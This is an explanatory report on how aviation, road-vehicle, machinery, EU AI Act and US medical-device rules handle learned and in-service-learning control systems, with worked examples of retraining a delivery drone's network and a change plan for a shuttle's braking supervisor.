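EASA has begun to write guidance on reinforcement learning, but this is not a step towards learning in service. Its Concept Paper Issue 02, from March 2024, set objectives for machine-learning systems that assist people (Level 1) or work alongside them (Level 2). EASA described these as a first set of usable objectives and a basis for later rules, not as definitive guidance. In June 2026 it released Proposed Issue 03, which adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (systems built on explicit rules and logic) and Level 3, advanced automation, where the human user may be elsewhere or absent. The announcement by EASA (2026) doesn't mention learning in service.

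A controller can learn by trial and error in a simulator and then fly with its parameters frozen, as the network in the simulated X-62A did. The FAA would class such a controller as learned AI. The controller on the Citation business jet also used reinforcement learning, but it learned in flight, which makes it learning AI. So EASA could accept controllers like the X-62A's while excluding those like the Citation's.

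Supervised learning can also take place in service. The Neural Barriers supervisor used it to retrain its network during flight on measured examples. It would therefore fall outside the draft SAE and EUROCAE standard, even though supervised learning is the training method the standard covers.

### Proposals and slipping dates

| Document | Status | Learning in service |
|---|---|---|
| FAA roadmap | Plan, published in 2024 | A research topic with lower priority |
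| EASA's NPA 2025-07 | Proposal, awaiting EASA's responses to comments | Not permitted in certified environments |
| EASA's Proposed Issue 03 | Draft guidance, comments closed in August 2026 | Not mentioned in the announcement |
| ARP6983 / ED-324, first issue | Draft, due in December 2026 | Excluded |

The public comment period on NPA 2025-07 closed in March 2026. In September, AVweb reported that EASA had not yet responded to the comments, and that a second proposal, which had not yet appeared, would apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation. The exclusion of online learning remains a proposal until EASA adopts the rules.

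The joint standard is also late. SAE's first ballot, which closed in April 2025, drew about 1,800 comments. That August, the committee planned a second ballot for March 2026 and publication for June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* now lists the standard as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. The committee had planned to publish worked examples in the second quarter of 2026, but EUROCAE now expects its document on use cases at the end of June 2027, along with an analysis of what the standard would need in order to cover reinforcement learning.

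The FAA planned two draft policy documents for the end of 2024. In one, it would tell applicants to disclose any use of AI early, and in the other, it would list points for them to discuss with the agency. It planned to follow these with papers on specific uses in early 2026, but set no date for formal advisory circulars. The FAA doesn't seem to have issued a policy on learning AI since then. Its 2026 publications on run-time assurance and runway alignment were research.

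In the meantime, both authorities can deal with applicants one at a time. The FAA records the criteria for each project in an issue paper, and EASA can refer to Issue 02 in a similar document for an individual project. An applicant could in principle bring a learning system to either authority, but would also have to propose most of the assurance method.

### How critical may a frozen model be?

The new draft standard requires a frozen model and also limits how serious the effects of its failure can be. Aviation has five assurance levels, from A, for functions whose failure could be catastrophic, to E, for those whose failure has no effect on safety. The draft covers functions only up to Level C, which corresponds to a major failure. If the hazard assessment gives a higher level, SAE International and EUROCAE say the applicant can't use the standard. This rules out an airliner's main flight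 controller, even one that never changes after approval.

Conventional system-safety standards can allow a lower assurance level for one component if an independent component at the full level contains its failures. With a supervisor at Level A, a learned controller might need only Level C. The controller would still have to be frozen, because the draft standard excludes adaptive models at every level.

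The FAA lists run-time assurance as a research topic and raises three questions about it:

- Did the designers build the evaluation model correctly?
- If the backup system can guarantee safety, why isn't it the primary system?
- How confident can anyone be that the backup really guarantees safety?

The second question has a good answer. Many backups, such as halting a taxiing aircraft, keep the vehicle safe only by giving up the task. The other two questions are harder because their answers depend on how closely the supervisor's equations match the plant.

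The FAA asks these questions about learned AI, so under the present roadmap even good answers would not lead to approval of a controller that learns in flight.

### Retraining a drone's controller

An example of one update, from start to finish, shows how the rules for frozen models work. Suppose a company operates 100 small delivery drones. A neural network predicts how much extra thrust each motor needs in gusty wind, and a conventional controller adds that thrust to its commands. The network learned from recorded flights labeled with the extra thrust each motor turned out to need.

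A bad prediction by the network could make a drone lose control. On an airliner, a system that could cause loss of control would need a very high assurance level, but the FAA suggests that Level D may be appropriate for such a system on a small uncrewed aircraft. The network would therefore be within the draft standard's limit.

After a year, the drones start to serve a coastal town. The company has declared that they can fly in gusts of up to 15 m/s, but few of the training flights had gusts above 12. The following steps combine the FAA's requirements, EASA's proposal and the draft standard:

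1. The company detects the problem. It tracks how often the predicted thrust is within 5% of the thrust needed, and the figure falls from 99% to 96%. EASA's proposal would require measurable indicators of this kind, along with traceable records.
2. It limits the risk. While engineers investigate, the drones stay on the ground whenever forecasts show gusts above 12 m/s. This is ordinary continued-safety work and doesn't depend on the network.
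3. Engineers prepare new data. They check the sensors, select coastal flights and divide them into separate sets for training, validation and testing. They keep each flight within one set, because two measurements taken a tenth of a second apart are nearly identical. If one went into training and the other into testing, the test would be too easy.
4. They revisit the safety assessment. If the coastal route takes the drones over crowded beaches, a crash could do more harm and the assurance level may rise.
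5. They retrain the network and freeze it, with a record of the data, the training settings and the final parameters.
6. They test the frozen network against thresholds fixed in advance. If the requirement allows a dangerous prediction in at most one situation in 1,000, showing this with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 independent situations without a single dangerous prediction.
7. They install it on the flight computer and check that it gives the same answers there as it did on the training computer. Ordinary software methods apply to this step.
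8. They test the whole drone, including its supervisor, in old and new conditions. Training on strong gusts may have made the predictions worse in light wind.
9. They submit the evidence. Once the authority accepts it, all 100 drones receive the same version and the monitoring starts again.

If the network fails at step 6 and the engineers use those failures to improve it, they need a new test set, because otherwise they would be fitting the network to the test.

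The draft standard treats the network and its data processing as one unit, called a machine learning constituent. System requirements for performance and data quality apply to this unit, and conventional engineering methods apply to the rest of the system. SAE International and EUROCAE describe a deployed model as software that is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. A retrained network is different software, so the old version's qualification doesn't cover it.

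The FAA recognises that this work limits how often a designer can release updates. It wants future methods to include sufficient but proportionate ways of assuring a revision. For the drones, that could mean repeating the tests that involve wind but not the ones for the landing gear.

### If the drone learned in flight

If each drone updated its own network 20 times a second, as often as the Citation's controller improved its estimate of future cost, each drone would produce 72,000 versions of its network an hour.

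| Step | Could the drone complete it in flight? |
|---|---|
| Detect the problem | Yes, if its sensors are right |
| Limit the risk | Partly, by slowing down or landing |
| Prepare independent data | Only crudely, since all the new data come from one flight |
| Revisit the safety assessment | No; engineers would have to cover every possible version beforehand |
| Freeze and record the version | It could log each version, but would use it at once |
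| Test it | Only against cases stored in advance |
| Check it on the flight computer | Yes, for the fixed code that runs it |
| Test the whole drone | No |
| Obtain approval | No, unless the authority had approved the learning process |

Computing power may be sufficient for the tests, since running 3,000 stored cases on 20 versions a second takes 60,000 predictions a second, which is feasible for a small network. But the stored cases can become invalid when the drone changes. If a propeller chips in flight, the drone needs more thrust from that motor, so a network that has adapted correctly will give the wrong answers for stored cases from undamaged drones. The test would reject the update that the drone needs, and a looser test would accept it along with harmful updates.

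Passing the test also means less when many versions are tested. A version that makes a dangerous prediction in one of every 1,000 situations has about a 5% chance of passing a test of 3,000 situations. That is acceptable for one version a year, but a system that keeps trying new versions will eventually find a bad one that passes.

Learning in service can also weaken continued-safety programmes, which work by using a fault on one aircraft to warn the operators of all the others. After a day of learning separately, 100 drones have 100 different networks. Engineers may learn little about the other 99 from a near miss on one, and they may be unable to reproduce the near miss unless they kept the exact version of the network that was running.

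The company could get part of the benefit by having a drone train a candidate network during the flight without letting it control the motors. Engineers could then test the candidate after landing. The version in control would stay fixed, so this seems to fit the FAA's definition of learned AI. It is less clear whether EASA would accept it, because EASA excludes online learning during operations, not just the use of the result.

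### The reasons for excluding it

The authorities mainly worry that a system can learn the wrong thing. The FAA warns that a learning system may pick up anomalous or inaccurate information, or lessons that don't generalise, and so become less safe than it was at approval. The X-15 and Rohrs's example are reasons to take this seriously even when the learning rule is simple.

Responsibility is another reason. The FAA holds the designer accountable for what a system does, and wants applicants to treat AI as a tool that can't be responsible for anything. A designer can hardly vouch for a version that didn't exist when the aircraft left the factory. Pilots also need to know how their automation behaves and fails, and their training may no longer apply if that behaviour changes between flights.

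EASA makes the more practical argument that offline updates and in-service monitoring keep adaptation within a process that inspectors can audit. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggests asking applicants how they will detect and manage data drift, a change over time in the data that a system receives. It also lists performance loss and unexpected behaviour among the problems to look for after deployment. When monitoring raises an alarm about any of these, people investigate it and decide what to change.

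The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants more restrictions. It told Halldale that "black box" systems are unsuitable for safety-critical uses when nobody can understand or trace their decisions. That standard would also exclude many frozen networks.

### The case for admitting it

The best argument for in-service learning is that a damaged aircraft can't wait for an update. The nine steps might take weeks, while a pilot with a jammed tail surface may have minutes. A frozen controller may be useless against damage that its engineers didn't foresee. In such an emergency, the risk that a controller learns badly has to be weighed against the risk of flying with one that can't learn.

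This argument is persuasive for emergencies, but much less so for drones whose network predicts poorly in strong wind, because they can stay on the ground until engineers have fixed the problem. Frozen models are still a safety risk there. If the company hadn't noticed the fall to 96%, the drones would have kept flying with a network that didn't suit their route.

Verified parameter ranges, or a supervisor like the one around ASTM's learning autopilot, would partly meet the FAA's demand for assurance of the learning itself, at least while the learner makes only small adjustments.

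Recurrent certification, which the FAA mentions, would similarly require the authority to limit how far a controller's parameters could move between inspections, because an inspection provides little evidence about a controller that has since changed. Someone would also have to show that every controller within that limit was safe. In a large network, small changes to every weight can add up to a large change in the command, so limiting only how far the weights move would give little protection.

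EASA describes its restrictions as initial, and the FAA wants to gain experience at low risk before moving to passenger aircraft. The FAA notes that experimental aircraft can fly with AI without the assurance that airliners need, and that small uncrewed aircraft are well suited to early trials. Researchers could use such flights to collect the evidence on in-service learning that the authorities lack. However, the roadmap's near-term projects and milestones are almost all about learned AI, so neither the FAA nor the standards committee has a planned date for judging that evidence.

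## How do rules for road vehicles, machinery and medical devices handle change after approval?

Outside aviation, some regulators let a manufacturer describe future changes in its first application, and changes that stay within that description need no new approval. American medical-device law has the most developed version of this. European machinery and AI law contain parts of it, while road vehicle rules still mostly require the manufacturer to go back to the authority.

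### Software updates for road vehicles

UN Regulation 156 has governed vehicle software updates since 2021 in countries that approve vehicle types before sale. A manufacturer needs a certificate for its update process, renewed every three years. For each update, the manufacturer must determine whether the new software affects anything an authority has approved, such as the brakes. If it does, the manufacturer must ask the authority to extend the approval or grant a new one. An identification number links the vehicle's software to its approval. GlobalAutoRegs (2025), a website that tracks vehicle rules, lists an August 2025 proposal to revise the provisions on these numbers.

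These rules suit a frozen model, because a retrained network is a new version of the software, but they fit in-service learning badly. The regulation defines an update as a package that brings software to a new version. A network that rewrites its own weights on the road receives no package, even though its braking may change as much as it would after a download. The manufacturer must also keep data for checking that the installed software is the recorded version, and a network that had changed itself would fail this check. If the designers stored the learned weights separately, the software would pass, but the check wouldn't cover those weights.

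### The new regulation on driverless vehicles

On 24 June 2026 the UN's vehicle forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Countries normally have six months to object to a new UN regulation, so this one is unlikely to take effect before 2027. The forum also considered a parallel Global Technical Regulation, which suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

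According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative told the forum in March that both texts rely less on pass/fail tests than on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and monitoring in service. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) states that the parallel text requires virtual, track and real-world testing, and reporting after deployment.

Under this approach, a manufacturer that retrains a driving network would have to show that its safety case still holds for the new version. UN regulations normally require the manufacturer to tell the approval authority about changes to an approved type, and the authority decides whether to require more tests. Monitoring in service can expose a bad update only once vehicles are driving with it. The published summaries of the two texts don't mention vehicles that learn on the road. The forum's experts are also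 drafting guidance on interpreting the requirements and planned to discuss it in September 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

Manufacturers can use several voluntary standards to build the safety case. UL 4600 describes what a safety case for an autonomous vehicle should contain. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise even when nothing has broken, for example when a camera system misidentifies a white lorry as sky. ISO/PAS 8800 covers the development and use of AI components in road vehicles.

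| Document | Status | What to do when a learned component changes |
|---|---|---|
| UL 4600 | Voluntary American standard, third edition 2023 | Find the claims that the change affects and update the argument and evidence |
| ISO 21448 | International standard, 2022 | Look again for situations that the function handles unsafely |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Publicly available specification, 2024, which ranks below a full standard | Repeat the affected work on data, training and testing |

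UL 4600 also calls for safety performance indicators, measurements that show whether a claim in the safety case remains true in use. If the safety case for a braking supervisor includes the claim that brake effectiveness never falls below 0.6, one indicator would count the times it does. A manufacturer could, in principle, use a safety case to argue for the safety of a learning process instead of a particular version of the controller, but the standards don't make the safety of that process any easier to prove.

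### Machinery that learns

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), is the rule most directly relevant to a supervisor that learns. It applies from 20 January 2027 and covers products such as industrial robots, but not cars or aircraft.

Under this law, the route to approval depends on whether the supervisor learns. A fixed supervisor probably counts as a "logic unit to ensure safety functions". Its manufacturer may assess it without outside help if it follows European standards that cover all the relevant requirements. But safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" always need assessment by an independent body. That body can examine a specimen of the product, verify every unit, or approve the manufacturer's quality system.

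This stricter category applies only to learning that ensures a safety function. A robot arm with a learned controller behind a fixed supervisor would therefore fall outside it, provided the controller itself performs no safety function. This gives manufacturers a legal reason to confine learning to the controller.

The regulation's definitions don't include "self-evolving". Cristal Standards (2025), a compliance firm, argues that the term also covers models frozen after training, because their behaviour evolved during training. Under this reading, most learned safety components would have to go to an independent body. The term seems to better describe behaviour that is still changing, but manufacturers can't be sure until the authorities or a court decide what it covers.

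The European Union doesn't prohibit learning in machinery, but it limits what may change:

- The manufacturer must set the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment.
- Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could lead to a hazardous situation, even during a learning phase.
- A self-evolving control system must not make the machine act outside its defined task and movement space.
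- People must be able to correct the machine at any time to keep it safe.

A supervisor that re-estimates one number within a verified range could probably meet these requirements, but one that keeps retraining a whole network, like Neural Barriers, probably couldn't.

The record-keeping rules would also be demanding. A self-evolving control system must allow data on its safety decisions to be recorded and kept for a year. A controller that makes 100 such decisions a second, eight hours a day and 250 days a year, would make 720 million in that time. A separate log of uploaded safety software versions must cover five years. It is unclear from the text whether a version that the machine produced itself counts as uploaded.

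Anyone who makes a "substantial modification" to a machine takes on the manufacturer's duties, and the machine needs a new assessment. A change is substantial only if the manufacturer didn't foresee or plan it, it raises the risk, and it makes certain additional protective measures necessary. Learning planned by the manufacturer is therefore not a substantial modification, but the manufacturer must include the hazards of the machine's intended evolution in the original risk assessment. If a robot learns something nobody foresaw, it is unclear who has modified it.

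Engineers have little official guidance on how to show that a learned safety component is good enough. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, classifies AI by how far existing safety standards can deal with it and by how a system uses it. A learned supervisor falls into the most demanding usage category because it takes part in safety decisions. A learned controller is easier to justify if the design separates it well enough from the safety function. The report contains no requirements, so the committee started a three-part follow-up, ISO/IEC TS 22440, to provide requirements, guidance and examples.

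### Changes determined in advance under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act addresses learning after sale more directly. Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that either affects compliance with the Act's requirements for high-risk systems or alters the system's intended purpose. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after such a change. Under the same article, changes to a high-risk system that continues to learn, and to its performance, are not a substantial modification if the provider determined them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation.

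Promising that a network will improve with experience would probably not be enough, because the provider has to determine what the changes will be. The article doesn't specify how wide a range of changes a provider may describe.

Article 15 requires accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It also requires providers to address feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence the data it later learns from. An overcautious braking supervisor can create such a loop by preventing the firm braking it would learn most from.

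These rules will apply later, and to fewer machines, than originally planned. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postpones the high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists individually, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It also adds machinery to the group of products, already including cars and aircraft, to which most of the Act does not apply directly. Article 43(4) will therefore not directly govern a supervisor in a car, an aircraft or a robot arm, but it will still apply to high-risk AI in medical devices.

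The European Commission must instead add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. These requirements must reflect Article 15 of the AI Act and the Act's rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reporting of serious incidents. They don't have to reflect Article 43, so its exception for changes determined in advance may not apply to machinery. The manufacturer of a learning robot would then have to rely on the words "not foreseen or planned" in the Machinery Regulation. EUROGIP, a French occupational risk organisation, notes that the practical effect will depend on what the Commission writes.

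High-risk systems already on the market when the requirements start to apply are exempt until their design changes significantly. The European Union extends this exemption to new units of the same model. A manufacturer could argue that learning changes a system's parameters but not its design. An authority might disagree if the learning greatly changed what the system does.

### Change plans for medical devices

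In December 2022 the US Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explicit power to approve a predetermined change control plan together with a medical device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without another application. The FDA's guidance of December 2024 recommends three parts:

- The description of modifications lists the specific changes that the manufacturer intends to make.
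- The modification protocol explains how it will collect data, retrain the model, test the result against criteria fixed in advance, and install the update.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, both separately and together, and explains how the protocol controls the risks.

A version that fails the tests can't go into use under the plan, and a significant change outside the plan needs a new application. An early example is Caption Guidance, software that helps people without specialist training take ultrasound images of the heart. The FDA authorised it in February 2020. According to the FDA's 2021 action plan for AI, the manufacturer used a predetermined change control plan for future modifications.

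Under the guidance, plans can cover changes made by software as well as by people. The manufacturer should state which will implement each change, and whether all devices will receive the same one. Automatic updates that differ from device to device are therefore possible in principle. But each change must be specific enough to test and must pass the protocol, so an update that installs itself would need a reliable automatic test on the device.

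A medical device can also adapt without such a plan if the rule for adapting is part of what the FDA reviewed. In May 2023 the agency cleared the iLet insulin pump, whose software starts from the patient's body weight and adjusts its dosing in response to glucose measurements. The pump is an adaptive controller in routine medical use. A wrong insulin dose usually takes many minutes to do harm, so an alarm can alert the patient before then. A braking controller has much less time, because a car travelling at 20 m/s with 10 metres to spare covers that distance in half a second.

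### An illustrative plan for a braking supervisor

A change plan for a vehicle supervisor could follow the FDA's three-part structure. The plan below is only an illustration that no authority has reviewed, and engineers would need data from real brakes to choose the numbers.

Suppose a driverless shuttle has a top speed of 20 m/s and, like the car in the earlier examples, a nominal braking limit of 5 m/s² and α = 1 per second. Let L be the lowest brake effectiveness its supervisor allows for. The shuttle leaves the factory with L = 0.60, so the supervisor allows 66.7 metres to stop from top speed. The plan lets the supervisor raise L to at most 0.70, which would cut this distance to 57.1 metres.

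| Part of the plan | Content |
|---|---|
| Permitted change | L may take any value from 0.60 to 0.70; everything else in the supervisor stays fixed |
| Data needed to raise L | 20 brakings at a commanded 2 m/s², spread over five dry days above 5 °C, with two independent speed sensors in agreement |
| New value | The lowest effectiveness consistent with any of the 20 measurements, minus 0.03, up to a maximum of 0.70 |
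| Acceptance test | 60 further brakings of the same kind without a shortfall, while the old value stays in use |
| Conditions for reverting to 0.60 | A single shortfall, rain, a temperature below 5 °C, disagreement between the sensors, or work on the brakes or tyres |
| Records | Every value used, the data behind it and the reason for each reversion |

Suppose the weakest of the 20 braking events produced a measured deceleration of 1.53 m/s², with an error of at most 0.07. The true deceleration was then at least 1.46, so the effectiveness was at least 0.73. The supervisor subtracts 0.03 and proposes L = 0.70.

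If the true effectiveness is below 0.70, a commanded 2 m/s² produces less than 1.40 m/s², so the measurement must be below 1.47. The supervisor therefore treats any measurement below 1.47 as a shortfall. This rule catches every case where the brakes are too weak for the new value, but it also rejects some good brakes. With an effectiveness of 0.75, for example, the measurement could be as low as 1.43.

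Sixty brakings without a shortfall show, with 95% confidence, that no more than about 5% of brakings in similar conditions would fall short. Passengers couldn't rely on that alone, so the supervisor must also be able to revert in time. At 20 m/s, reverting from 0.70 to 0.60 adds 9.5 metres to the stopping distance and reduces h by the same amount. As the shuttle approaches an obstacle, the supervisor's own braking command reaches 2 m/s² when h is about 12 metres. If the brakes prove too weak at that point, reverting leaves h at about 2.5 metres, which gives the supervisor about a fifth of a second to measure the shortfall and switch.

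The plan limits L to 0.70 because of this calculation. If L were 0.80, reverting would reduce h by 16.7 metres, more than the 12 available. With α = 4, the braking command would not reach 2 m/s² until h had fallen to 3 metres, which is too late to revert even from 0.70. Engineers who changed α would therefore need a new plan, even though L does not depend on α in the stopping-distance formula.

The impact assessment would weigh the benefit against the new risks. With L = 0.70, the supervisor starts to override a controller holding a steady 20 m/s at 77.1 metres from an obstacle instead of 86.7. But after a late reversion, the supervisor has to go from gentle to nearly full braking almost at once, which could throw a standing passenger to the floor. The manufacturer might have to require seat belts or lower the maximum value of L.

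No rule for road vehicles sets out a procedure for approving a plan like this. A manufacturer could present the adjustable L as part of the original braking system, much as a gain schedule is part of an approved flight controller. On a factory vehicle, the plan would be good evidence under the Machinery Regulation that the manufacturer had foreseen the change. An independent body might still have to assess the vehicle, because it's unclear whether re-estimating one number counts as "self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches".

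### What the plan can't cover

The reversion works only if the brakes are already weak when the supervisor checks them. If the shuttle passes the check and then runs onto wet leaves with 5 metres to spare, reverting would make h negative at once, and the shuttle might not stop in time. To guarantee safe reversion at any moment, the supervisor would have to keep in reserve the full 9.5 metres it gained by learning.

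Ice is outside the plan because it reduces the effectiveness to far below 0.60. The operator can keep the shuttle in the depot on cold days, but the plan can't protect it from a frozen patch on a road that seemed warm enough. The plan also can't cover faults that L doesn't describe, such as brakes that respond half a second late or pull to one side. If both speed sensors have the same error, the shuttle may pass every test with the wrong value.

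A plan for a neural network would be much harder to write. Engineers can approve a whole range of L because a lower value always makes the supervisor more cautious. Raising or lowering a network's weights has no such consistent effect, so permitted ranges for them would give little protection.

The manufacturer could limit the network's output instead. A network might estimate L from camera images of the road, with the supervisor keeping the estimate between 0.60 and 0.70. The weights could then change freely without taking L out of the approved range. But if the network revised its estimate every second, there wouldn't be time for 60 brakings between revisions, so safety would depend almost entirely on reverting in time.
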